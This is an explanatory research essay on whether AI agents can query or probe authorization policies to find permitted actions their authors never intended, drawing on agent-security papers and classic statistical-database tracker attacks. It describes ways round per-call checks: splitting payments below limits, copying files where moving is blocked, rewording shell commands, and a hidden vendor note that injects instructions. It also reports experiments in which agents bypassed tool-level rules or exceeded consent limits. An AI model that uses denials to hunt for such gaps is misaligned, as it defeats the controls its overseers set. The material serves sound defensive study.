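# Can AI agents use a queryable policy to find permitted actions nobody meant to allow?

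## What is a policy oracle, and what would it mean to search one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that read files, send emails, issue refunds or change the settings of a server. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. Nobody can fully predict which calls a model will make, so developers write a set of rules, called a policy, and have conventional software use it to decide which calls go through. Each time the software allows or refuses a call, the agent can learn a little about what the rules allow.

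Security engineers call a component an oracle when it gives a yes or no answer about something the questioner cannot inspect. A policy oracle is anything that reveals whether a policy allows an action. An agent can query it by asking directly or by attempting the action and seeing the result. Searching the oracle means making a series of queries, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, until the agent finds an allowed action that does what it wants. The concern is that a capable agent might find an action this way that the rules permit but the people who wrote them would have refused.

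### How software checks a tool call

A language model only produces text. A separate program, the host, runs the model, picks the tool calls out of its output, checks them against the policy, executes those that pass and returns the results. If the policy forbids a call, the agent receives a denial instead of a result. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, starts from this division. Since the model can act only through the software around it, that software should enforce the limits, and the model should have no part in it. AWS's product checks calls in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and blocks everything that no rule expressly permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the product's general release to 3 March.

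*Before the Tool Call* (2026) writes the check as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call with its parameters and context, P is a "passport" that records the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the set of rules. The function returns a decision D, which is allow, deny or escalate, and a signed log entry L. It must fail closed, so an expired passport or a missing policy results in a denial. It must also be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same decision and no language model takes part in the evaluation. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a host of this kind, has nearly the same function, but it returns "prompt" (ask a person) instead of "escalate" and includes the current state of the run among its inputs.

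Determinism is meant to help auditors, but it also makes a policy a good oracle. An answer stays true until the policy or the inputs change, so a questioner can collect answers without repeating questions.

The host's response to a denial matters just as much. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task and an enforcer checks every call against it. When the enforcer blocks a call, it returns the denial to the agent so that the agent can correct itself without human help. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes the general cycle. The agent forms beliefs about its situation, turns them into a plan, runs into the limits of its permissions, and acts. The output of each step then enters the model's context and changes its beliefs before the next step. A denial enters the context in the same way, so the loop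 that enforces the policy also gives the agent information about it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found written policies in 14, approval by a person at run time in 15, and configured boundaries, such as a list of permitted directories, in 16. The number of policy oracles is lower than 14, though. Wang and colleagues observe that production systems tend to fall back on plain-language instruction files, which the model itself interprets and may not obey. An agent with such a file has no use for an oracle, because it can read the rules.

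### Asking, listing, rehearsing and trying

The most direct way to question a policy is to ask whether it would allow one particular action. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the command *kubectl auth can-i* does this. A user types an action, such as creating a workload or reading a log, and learns whether it is allowed. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) gives the same question a standard form that any vendor can adopt. A request names a subject (who wants to act), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The reply is true or false, with an optional field for reasons. One message can carry several questions, and the caller can have the service stop at the first yes.

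In that standard, the caller is the host or whatever component enforces the decision. An agent gets the answers only if the host relays them or gives it a tool for querying the policy. But with the Kubernetes command, an agent that can run shell commands with a user's credentials can query the policy directly.

A caller can also request everything the policy permits, rather than asking about one action at a time. The OpenID Foundation's standard includes search functions that let the caller leave one element of the question blank and receive every value that would make the answer yes: all the actions Alice may perform on an account, all the accounts she may read, or all the people who may read a given account. Kubernetes' *SelfSubjectRulesReview* similarly lists what the current user can do within one section of a cluster, with a warning that the list may be incomplete. An agent that requests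 its list of tools from AWS's gateway gets similar information without asking about permissions. *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the gateway leaves out tools the policy would always refuse and keeps any tool for which some call could be allowed. The policy can therefore still deny a call to a listed tool if the agent uses the wrong parameters.

A policy can also be queried through a dry run. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes a tool for people who write and debug identity and access management (IAM) rules. They pick a user or role and name some actions and resources, and the simulator works out how AWS would decide, without sending a real request. For most kinds of rule, it also shows the exact statement that allowed or explicitly denied the action. For organisation-wide rules, it gives the decision but withholds the matching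 statement "for security reasons". AWS evidently regards the text of these rules as more sensitive than the decisions they produce. The simulator's results can differ from live behaviour, so AWS recommends checking them against the real environment.

Finally, an agent can try the action. AWS's sample denial from the gateway reads, in part, "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)", so the caller can tell that no permission matched, rather than that a specific prohibition applied. This is the only one of the four methods that carries out the action if it is allowed, such as sending an email or moving money, while a denial changes only the log. That is hardly a drawback for an agent that wants the action to happen, and the answer is more dependable than one from a simulator or an incomplete list because it comes from the live check.

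A designer also cannot remove the oracle by leaving out the permission queries, because any host that lets an agent see its denials lets it test the policy one attempt at a time.

An agent can learn from a refusal only if it can tell it apart from a technical fault, such as a storage error, and systems differ in how clearly they separate the two. Gazitt and colleagues return a denial as a successful reply containing "false" and a service failure as an error code. Inside a batch, however, an individual failure can also come back as "false", and only the optional reason field would show the difference.

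### Why designers answer the questions

The case for permission queries is strong and long predates AI agents. Red Hat's *Authorization APIs*, which reproduces the Kubernetes descriptions, says users "should always be able to check whether they can perform an action". Kubernetes recommends its permission list for interfaces that show or hide buttons, and OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, recommends its action search for the same purpose. Showing people only the buttons they can use saves them time and reduces complaints.

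Agents also have reason to query a policy because they plan, and a plan that fails at step nine for lack of a permission wastes the first eight steps and may leave a change half-finished. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have to inspect resources before it can determine which permissions its possible plans would require. The paper proposes explicitly authorising a limited amount of exploration, having the agent look for a plan that fits within its current permissions, and requiring separate approval for any further permissions. This scheme requires the agent to know the limits of its permissions so that it can plan within them.

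The alternative is to ask a person each time, which works badly. Wang and colleagues describe coding sessions in which a single task sets off dozens of approval prompts, and the user starts clicking through them without reading. Letting software answer some of these questions leaves fewer for the user.

Standards bodies are now extending the same service to agents. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) maps tool calls in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, onto the OpenID standard. One of its stated aims is to help the agent's side understand how authorisation will work. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that its working group had adopted the profile as an official draft.

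AWS also argues that filtering the tool list improves safety, because an agent cannot attempt to use a tool it does not know exists. That seems right, but the agent can also learn from the list that each remaining tool will work under some conditions, which is useful to anyone looking for those conditions.

### Two payments below the limit

Suppose a company requires a second approver for any payment of $10,000 or more. A clerk receives an invoice for $16,000 and pays $8,000 in the morning and $8,000 in the afternoon, so no second person looks at it. Both payments comply with the rule, but whoever wrote the rule would almost certainly have refused to allow the two together.

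This is an unintended permitted action, meaning an action or sequence of actions that a policy allows but its authors would have refused. The example applies to agents with little change. One of AWS's sample rules for its gateway permits a transfer of funds when the amount is less than $10,000. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, standard policies in its rule language "consider only the current request", so the second transfer is allowed regardless of the first. Limiting a running total requires a separate kind of rule, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a template for one. With a cap of 3,000 and transfers of 1,000 each, that rule allows the first two transfers and blocks the third, which would reach the cap.

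A policy can permit a single action that nobody meant to allow. Shi and colleagues mention an agent that can use its permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The same permission allows both, although the agent should do only the first.

Let R be the set of actions and sequences that the rules allow, and W the set that the policy's authors would accept if asked. The unintended permitted actions are those in R but not in W. (Actions in W but not in R are harmless ones that the policy blocks, and they give agents an innocent reason to look for another route.) A policy oracle answers questions about R, and no query in any of the four forms can show whether an action is in W. If the company owes $8,000 on each of two unrelated invoices, paying both is proper, and the oracle gives the same two yeses as it does for the split invoice. If an agent takes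 "allowed" to mean "acceptable", further queries won't correct the mistake.

W is also hard to define, because a policy's authors disagree with one another and never considered many cases. The split payment is a clear example only because the purpose of a second approver is obvious.

### What a questioner can gain

One possible gain is knowledge of the rules, for instance that the limit is $10,000. Gazitt and colleagues warn in their security notes that a malicious actor could send many requests to work out what policies a service contains. Their remedy is to authenticate the caller. That keeps strangers out, but an agent's host would pass authentication, and if it relays the decisions, the agent still learns from them.

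Answers can also reveal protected facts, because decisions depend on data. One of AWS's sample rules grants bulk discounts only to customers with platinum status, so an allowed discount reveals that the customer has that status. The reasons given for decisions reveal more. In examples from Gazitt and colleagues, one refusal comes with the message that the resource does not exist and another with the message that the subject is a viewer of it, so a questioner who sees both knows which document exists. In the classic attacks on statistical databases and encrypted messages, attackers were after facts like these more than the rules themselves.

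For agents, the most important gain is a usable gap, which is an allowed route to an effect that the policy was supposed to prevent. An effect is the change in the world that the rule is meant to govern, whichever tool call causes it. In the payment example, the effect is $16,000 leaving the company on one person's authority.

These gains can occur separately. An auditor may know every line of a policy and find no gap in it. An agent whose payment of $16,000 fails may immediately try two payments of $8,000 and succeed, without ever learning where the limit lies. So showing that queries can reconstruct a policy doesn't establish that agents will find gaps in it.

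An agent can do this without being hostile. Shi and colleagues assume a capable adversary who manipulates the prompts or documents that an agent reads, and such an adversary would make matters worse. But AWS begins its own case for external controls by observing that agents "find multiple ways to solve problems", which is why people use them. Suppose an agent is told to settle the $16,000 invoice by the end of the day, but the host refuses the payment and the second approver is on holiday. Two smaller payments would complete the task. After a technical fault, a developer would want the agent to try another way, and nothing in the agent's goal distinguishes a fault from a refusal. Experiments are needed to find out how often today's agents treat a denial as one more obstacle.

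## Why do rules checked one action at a time permit things nobody intended?

An agent can find only the gaps that a policy contains, however many queries it makes. Most of these gaps exist because the people who write the rules care about results, such as money leaving the company or customer records reaching an outsider, while the host checks one tool call at a time. The same result can come from different calls, or from several calls together.

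### Rules about tools and rules about effects

Suppose a company wants to keep customer records out of a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. An administrator forbids the tool that moves files to move anything there. The rule works as written, but an agent can still copy the records into the folder or create a new file there with the same contents. The vendor gets the records either way.

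Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested this case with real file-handling software. They call a tool call that produces an effect a "path", and they point out that a policy is about effects, while the host allows or denies paths. Their tool-level policy prohibited only the move tool. The model gpt-5.4-nano copied the file directly in 15 of 20 runs, and gpt-6-luna did so in 6 of 20. In these runs, the agents began with a tool the rule did not cover, without searching for one, and never saw a denial.

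The effect-level policy blocked every tool that could write to the folder, and no file got there in 60 runs with three models. But the policy was still a list of tools. It worked because the list was complete, and one more tool that writes files could have bypassed it.

A policy that blocks any action that no rule permits, as AWS's does, reduces this risk because a new tool starts out forbidden. But if agents need the copy tool for ordinary work, someone has to permit it and remember the vendor's folder when they do.

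The problem is worst with a shell, a single tool that can run almost any program. In the public policy files that Lian and colleagues collected, 437 of 468 rules against shell commands match a command's opening words or a text pattern, but most commands can be written in more than one way. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that a rule against a command covers the form the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code's file rules cover the agent's own file tools and some common commands, but not a script that opens files itself. To block such scripts, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system keeps every process away from the protected files.

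A sandbox enforces a rule about the effect itself, such as reading a file, because every attempt to read one goes through the operating system. Few effects have a single point where a rule can be enforced like this. Customer data can leave a company by email, upload, shared link or support ticket, and often no single component monitors all of these routes.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes "effect contracts" for tools. A contract would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere, so that the host could compare a call's possible effects with the policy. Someone would have to keep the contracts accurate, because a tool that begins forwarding its input to an outside service has a new effect even if its name and parameters stay the same.

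A rule that specifies the right effect can also lose part of its meaning when it is translated for the software that enforces it. In an example from the same survey, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the system then issues a credential that authorizes the agent to send mail, without including those limits. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would deliver the summary, or anything else, to Bob.

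### Steps that break a rule only in combination

Covering every tool does not help when each call is acceptable but the combination is not, as with the split invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves no numerical limit. A user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and give an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

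Asking a person to approve each call does not solve this, because an approval prompt also usually shows only one action. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests were visibly wrong, and others only in light of earlier steps. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A full log of earlier events reduced this to 32.5%, and a summary that spelled out the combined consequence of the steps reduced it to 24.2%. The reduction from the log was large, but the further reduction from the summary could be due to chance.

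Commercial products have similar problems. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the agent permissions offered by AWS, Google and Microsoft restrict categories of tools but do not check whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read and written. AWS's temporal policies go somewhat further, since they can cap a running total. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) collects seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed products. Twelve concerned effects that went beyond what an approval covered. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something relevant had changed, such as the script it applied to.

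Adding agents increases the number of possible combinations of actions. In another example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent with authority to buy one item delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each of them to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A single agent can cause the same problem by retrying a purchase that timed out but went through. The survey's remedy is a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before buying it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case from a competitive setting with several agents, where a monitor built to police delegation missed harm that resulted from an authorised action. The paper presents this as a new instance of a problem access-control researchers already knew about, which seems fair.

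In all these cases, a monitor could in principle catch the violation, but it would take work to keep the necessary records, such as the money spent so far, the origin of each file, or the purchases other agents had made.

### A failure that no single run contains

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that better records are not always enough. Their subject is the "compositional authorization failure". This is a run in which every action passes its own check but the run as a whole violates the global policy, or a set of such runs that violate it jointly. The global policy is what the user actually authorised, and it has five parts:

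- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that the purpose entitles it to use.
- **Provenance:** outputs do not draw on untrusted or unrelated sources in forbidden ways.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within the agreed scope, both individually and in total.
- **Delegation:** an agent uses delegated authority only after someone or something has confirmed that it still holds.

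Limits on purpose are the hardest to check one action at a time. In the paper's main example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free, but the reasons for the user's busy slots must not affect what it offers. The assistant offers slot 10 when one of the busy slots holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that same busy slot holds a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so either offer is fine by itself. But the assistant's choice changed with a fact it was not supposed to use, and someone who knew its habits could learn about the interview from the offer.

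Pandey and colleagues write the restriction as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

The declared purpose and other ordinary inputs are low, and hi is the sensitive information that the agent can read. D selects the part of hi that the agent may use for that purpose, in this case which slots are free. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the features of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. If everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, these features of its disclosure must also be the same.

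Computer scientists call the record of one run a trace. A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or fails on its own, such as "total payments stay below $10,000". A hyperproperty is a requirement on a whole set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider, who introduced the term, showed that hyperproperties can express policies that trace properties cannot. For example, a promise to keep a website's average response time under one second is a hyperproperty, because one slow response doesn't show whether the operator has broken the promise. The purpose restriction is also a hyperproperty, and two runs are enough to show a violation.

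A monitor that sees only one run at a time cannot enforce this restriction. Any run compared with itself has the same inputs and the same disclosures, so a single run always satisfies the restriction. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, it must therefore let every run pass, and so it misses every violation.

This holds even if the monitor has the complete history of the run and uses the best available model as a judge. Some systems label sensitive data and follow the labels through a computation, but here the message contains no sensitive value. The assistant offers a slot that really is free, and the interview affects only which free slot it offers.

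A monitor can avoid the theorem's limit by accepting false alarms, for instance by blocking every proposal made after the assistant has read the titles of calendar entries. It can also compare runs, live or in a later audit. Comparison gives less certainty than the calendar example suggests, because language models' outputs are partly random. A difference between two offers may be due to chance, so an auditor needs many runs and gets statistical evidence at best. The designer's remaining option is to change what the agent sees. An assistant that receives only the free and busy times cannot base its offer on an interview. This looks like the obvious solution for a calendar, though the assistant loses whatever help the titles would have given it.

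The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and Pandey and colleagues say that its ingredients are decades old. It is still useful to anyone who hopes that a smarter guard on each run will eventually catch everything. It matters less for agents that search for gaps. The people who wrote the policy would not object to an offer of slot 10 or slot 11, so neither offer is an unintended permitted action. An agent trying to finish a blocked task would not find a usable route in this failure. It could find only the two previous kinds of gap: an effect that a tool-level rule doesn't cover, or a total that nobody is adding up.

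### What happened when Pandey and colleagues tested models

Pandey and colleagues first gave nine language models, acting as judges, ten variants of the calendar example, repeated three times each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in any of the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three trials, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless controls, so this was probably general caution. All nine blocked an obviously improper email every time, so they were not simply lenient. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

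The judges were bound to do poorly in the one-action view because they lacked the information they needed. The side-by-side results are more informative because they show that most current models can recognise the violation once they have both runs. But the reported counts cover only pairs that did leak, so they don't measure how often the models would raise false alarms on harmless pairs.

The researchers also checked the published designs of six existing guardrails against eight classes of failure, but did not test the software. The strongest designs covered seven classes, and none compared separate runs.

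Another experiment tested whether an agent would commit a failure that can be caught by monitoring a single run. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had consented to. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no clear difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total eliminated the failures and blocked none of the harmless control runs. Gemma-4, another open-weight model, had the same opportunity to exceed the limit but never did, even without a guard.

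Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none of the kinds of failure the researchers tested for. It refused a planted instruction to forward data in 10 of 10 runs and kept within a narrow consent limit in 10 of 10. In 80 runs of a scheduling test, it showed no sign of letting hidden reasons affect its offers. Because the samples are small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% for each of the first two tests and 3.7% for the scheduling test, at 95% confidence.

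The scheduling result was almost the opposite, because an early analysis counted a difference in wording as a statistically stable leak. The wording was irrelevant to the policy, and the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. Anyone who audits agents by comparing runs will also have to decide which differences matter.

### Why nobody can check every set of rules in advance

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that when permitted actions can themselves change permissions, no general procedure can determine whether some sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden result. An administrator therefore cannot always avoid the limits of monitoring by proving beforehand that the rules are safe.

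Their model is a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file (subjects count as objects too). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner, which lets him give Joe the right to read it.

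A command "leaks" a right if it puts the right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Sam's gift to Joe counts as a leak, although there is nothing wrong with it. To ask a useful question, such as whether Joe could pass the right on, the administrator first removes Sam and any other trusted users from the table.

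*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* gives an easy case, in which Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants this right can be run only by someone who already has it. So nobody can ever obtain it, and the table is safe for that right.

Harrison and colleagues showed that no method works for all cases by building rules that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on that square and, if the machine is reading it, the machine's internal state. Ownership links each square to the next. Each command performs one step of the machine's program, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. One right appears in the table only if the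 machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always tell whether this right leaks could also tell whether any given program reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

The proof depends on commands that can perform several operations at once and can create new subjects without limit. Restricting either one changes the answer:

| Restriction | Can a procedure decide whether a right leaks? |
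|---|---|
| None | No, not in general, and there is even one fixed set of commands for which no procedure handles every starting table |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but probably in exponential time if the procedure must handle any such set of commands |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time |

Harrison and colleagues acknowledged that systems with single-operation commands are too limited to be realistic. Even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. Real computers can hold only a finite number of objects, so the question is decidable for them in theory, but not easy. Other restrictions are more useful. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in the same year for which the time needed to answer the question grows only in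 proportion to the system's size.

Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in the proof about single-operation commands. The main result stands, and they showed that it also holds for other definitions of safety, including whether a particular user can ever get a particular right to a particular file.

For AI agents, the result matters most when tools can create accounts, share folders, assign roles or start other agents with their own permissions. A policy with fixed permissions and a few spending limits is much simpler, and an administrator may well be able to check it completely. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

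Shi and colleagues make a similar-looking argument about the agents themselves. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and perform a forbidden deletion only if the program stops. No verifier can predict in every case whether such an agent will attempt the deletion. This is a good reason not to rely on certifying agents in advance, but it does not support Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that fixed permissions fail, because a host can refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it without having predicted the attempt.

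The 1976 result also doesn't prevent a search from finding a leak. If a right can leak, some finite sequence of commands leaks it, and trying every sequence in order of length would eventually find one. An administrator trying to confirm that no such sequence exists may have to search forever. Trying every sequence quickly becomes impractical, but a good search can avoid doing so. Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that finds compositional failures using a constraint solver and no language model. On a small model of the consent problem, the program took 118 seconds to list all 29,337 failures that were seven steps long, but less than a tenth of a second to find one shortest failure, even when it allowed for up to twelve steps. However, the program had a complete description of the rules, while an agent with only a policy oracle would have to learn about them from the oracle's answers.

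## How did permitted queries expose secrets in statistical databases?

In the 1970s, computer scientists studied databases that held personal records but let outsiders ask only statistical questions. They found that an outsider could work out an individual's confidential data using only permitted queries.

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989), a survey, gives the example of a hospital. Doctors may read a patient's whole record, while researchers may only ask for statistics, such as counts and averages, over groups of patients. A researcher describes a group, such as 42-year-old men who work for the ABC company, and the system computes the statistic from every matching record.

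This gives no protection when only one person matches. Suppose the researcher knows that Mr X is 42 and works for ABC, and the system reports one such patient. The researcher adds "with schizophrenia" and asks for the count again. The answer is 1 if Mr X has the diagnosis and 0 if he does not. Printed statistics can have the same flaw. Adam and Wortmann quote an account in which the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a list of statistics on 188 Illinois doctors in 1963. The list had so many categories that readers could pick out individuals.

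The obvious defence is to refuse any query about fewer than k people, where the administrator chooses k. The system must also refuse queries about nearly everyone. Otherwise a user could find one employee's salary by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for all employees. In a database of n records, the system therefore answers only when the group has between k and n − k members.

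### Finding Dodd's salary

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how this defence fails, using a made-up college with 12 employees. With k = 2, the system answers only queries about groups of 2 to 10 people. A user knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor and wants to find out her salary. The system won't give the total salary of female computer science professors, because Dodd is the only one. It won't give the total for the other 11 employees either.

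So the user asks about all the women. There are five, and they earn $90,000 in total. Next the user asks about the women who are not computer science professors. There are four, and they earn $75,000. Both groups are within the limits, so the system answers. The counts confirm that the groups differ by one person, so Dodd's salary must be the difference, $15,000.

Denning and colleagues call the group of four women a tracker. It works only for Dodd, and a user who wanted someone else's salary would need a different one. Jan Schlörer had already described trackers of this kind. The new discovery was the general tracker, a single group that a user can reuse to find any forbidden statistic in the database. In the college, the men are a general tracker, and these four totals are enough to find Dodd's salary:

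| Group | Members | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Anyone who is a man or a female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Anyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two totals cover everyone once and add up to $194,000. The last two also cover everyone but count Dodd twice, so they add up to $209,000. The difference is again $15,000.

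If C is the small group that the user may not ask about, T is the tracker and q is a total or a count, the calculation is:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

For this to work with every small group, T must have at least 2k members and at most n − 2k. C, which has fewer than k members, can then be added to either T or the rest of the database without exceeding the upper limit of n − k. In the college, a general tracker needs 4 to 8 members, so the seven men qualify. A similar formula works for groups that are too large, and no forbidden statistic takes more than six queries.

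### How common trackers are, and how easy to find

A general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4k records and they fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that queries can tell apart. For k = 2, that means at least eight people in at least five classes. Some databases with fewer classes also have a general tracker. For example, if eight people form two classes of four, either class can serve as the tracker. But if the classes have one, one, one and five members, there is no general tracker, because it would have to match exactly four people and no combination of classes does.

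Raising k doesn't solve the problem. No general tracker can exist once k is more than a quarter of n, but Denning and colleagues found that a pair of groups, one inside the other, can serve the same purpose for k up to a third of n. With k = 4, the college's system answers queries only about groups of four to eight people, and a user can still work out that Dodd gave $50 to political causes. Under stricter limits, trackers for particular individuals usually still exist, and the database is of little use for statistics.

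Varied records make a database worth studying, but they also make it vulnerable. Schlörer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in one medical database. Such a database easily has the 2k + 1 classes that guarantee a general tracker.

Trackers would matter less if users could not find them. In 1979 the evidence that they could was incomplete. Schlörer had calculated that if all values in a category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. Denning and Schlörer then showed in *A Fast Procedure for Finding a Tracker in a Statistical Database* (1980) that, as long as not too many records are identical, finding a tracker takes at most on the order of log₂ S queries, where S is the number of distinct possible records. For a million possible records, log₂ S is about 20, and doubling the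 number of possible records adds only 1.

Each step of a tracker attack passes its own check, as with the split invoice. The attack is a clear precedent for a user finding an unintended permitted action with a few queries.

The query count may not apply to AI agents, however. Trackers work because totals add up exactly, so a large group's total includes each member's full salary. A policy check returns only yes or no, and you usually can't subtract one such answer from another to get a third.

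### Limiting the overlap between queries

Tracker attacks compare groups that share most of their members, so a system could refuse a query whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton analysed this defence in *Secure Databases* (1979). They pointed out that an operating system can decide on each file access independently, while a database must also consider what the user has already learned.

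Limiting the overlap between queries slows an attack, but small overlaps can still expose a secret. Suppose each query must cover exactly two people, and any two queries may share at most one person. A user learns that Ann and Bob together earn $50,000, Ann and Cara $60,000, and Bob and Cara $70,000. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives twice Ann's salary, so Ann earns $20,000.

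Dobkin and colleagues generalised this to groups of exactly k people, where any two groups may share at most r members and the user already knows l of the values. The number of queries that the user needs to learn one more value is at least:

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

If each query covers a group of ten people, any two groups can share at most one person, and the user knows nothing in advance, it takes at least 10 queries to expose a secret. Dobkin and colleagues also constructed an attack that works if the database has at least 91 records. It needs 2k − 1 queries, where k is the group size, or 19 for groups of ten. With fewer than 55 records, no number of such queries is enough.

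The lower bound guarantees that no user acting alone can isolate a value, provided the administrator limits the overlap and stops each user before the minimum number of queries. A limit on group size alone does not guarantee this. But Adam and Wortmann judged that, for typical settings, the minimum is too low to be much of an obstacle. Several users can also pool their answers while each stays below the limit.

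Limiting the overlap between queries severely restricts honest users. Someone studying pay would normally ask for the total salary of all employees, then of the men, then of the women. The first group contains both of the others, so answering the first query rules out the next two. A hospital could not release statistics on all its patients and also on those receiving a particular treatment. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, concluded that overlap limits make a database useless for statistical studies. The system must also keep every user's query history and compare each new query with all the earlier ones. Auditing refuses only queries that would complete a disclosure, but it has its own problems, including refusals that give information away.

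### Answering from a random sample

All of these attacks depend on the user controlling exactly which records go into each answer. To limit that control, Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, proposed computing each statistic from a random sample of the records that match the query, keeping each record with probability p. The sample depends on the wording of the query, so a user who repeats it gets the same answer and can't average out the errors by repeating it.

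For a count over a group of m people, the typical relative error is:

√((1 − p) / (p × m))

If the system keeps half the records, the error is about 10% for a group of 100 people. If it keeps about 94% of them, the error falls to 1% for a group of 667. Errors are much larger for small groups. With half the records, a count of nine people is typically off by a third. An honest researcher studying a rare disease therefore gets less accurate answers than one studying the whole population.

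Trackers fail against this scheme because the sampling errors in two large groups are much bigger than one person's contribution. Denning simulated 50 tracker attacks on databases of different sizes, with the system keeping about 94% of the matching records. The attacker's estimates of how common an individual's characteristics were had an average error of 222% in a database of 100 records and 759% in one of 1,000, while honest users got more accurate statistics from larger databases.

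An attacker can still describe the same group in many ways, get a different sample each time and average the answers. Denning calculated that estimating the count for a group of 100 people to within one record would take about 100 queries if the system samples 94% of the records and about 1,500 if it samples half. Finding one person's salary with a tracker covering half of a 20,000-record database would take more than 85,000 estimates. Denning thought this would stop someone working by hand, but warned that a computer might be able to generate the queries. The system could be designed to detect different descriptions of the same group, but the attacker could also split the group into parts and add up the answers.

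*QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches automatically for revealing combinations of permitted queries. The researchers tested it on two real query systems, Diffix and TableBuilder, whose defences include adding noise to answers. Its attacks were as good as the best that experts had designed, and sometimes much better. The program searched on a copy of the software, so a cap on queries to the live system would not have limited the search. Creţu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send only a few hundred queries to the real target.

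*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) made the automated search 18 times faster and found stronger attacks. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) still lists the old method of subtracting totals among the threats to databases that people query through a language model.

### Why enough accurate answers reveal the data

For decades, researchers proposed defences and others found ways around them. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that part of the difficulty was unavoidable. They treated a database as a list of n secret bits, one for each person, such as 1 for someone with a disease and 0 for someone without it. A query counts the 1s in any chosen set of people, and the system may add an error to each answer. They studied how large the errors must be to keep an attacker from reconstructing the list.

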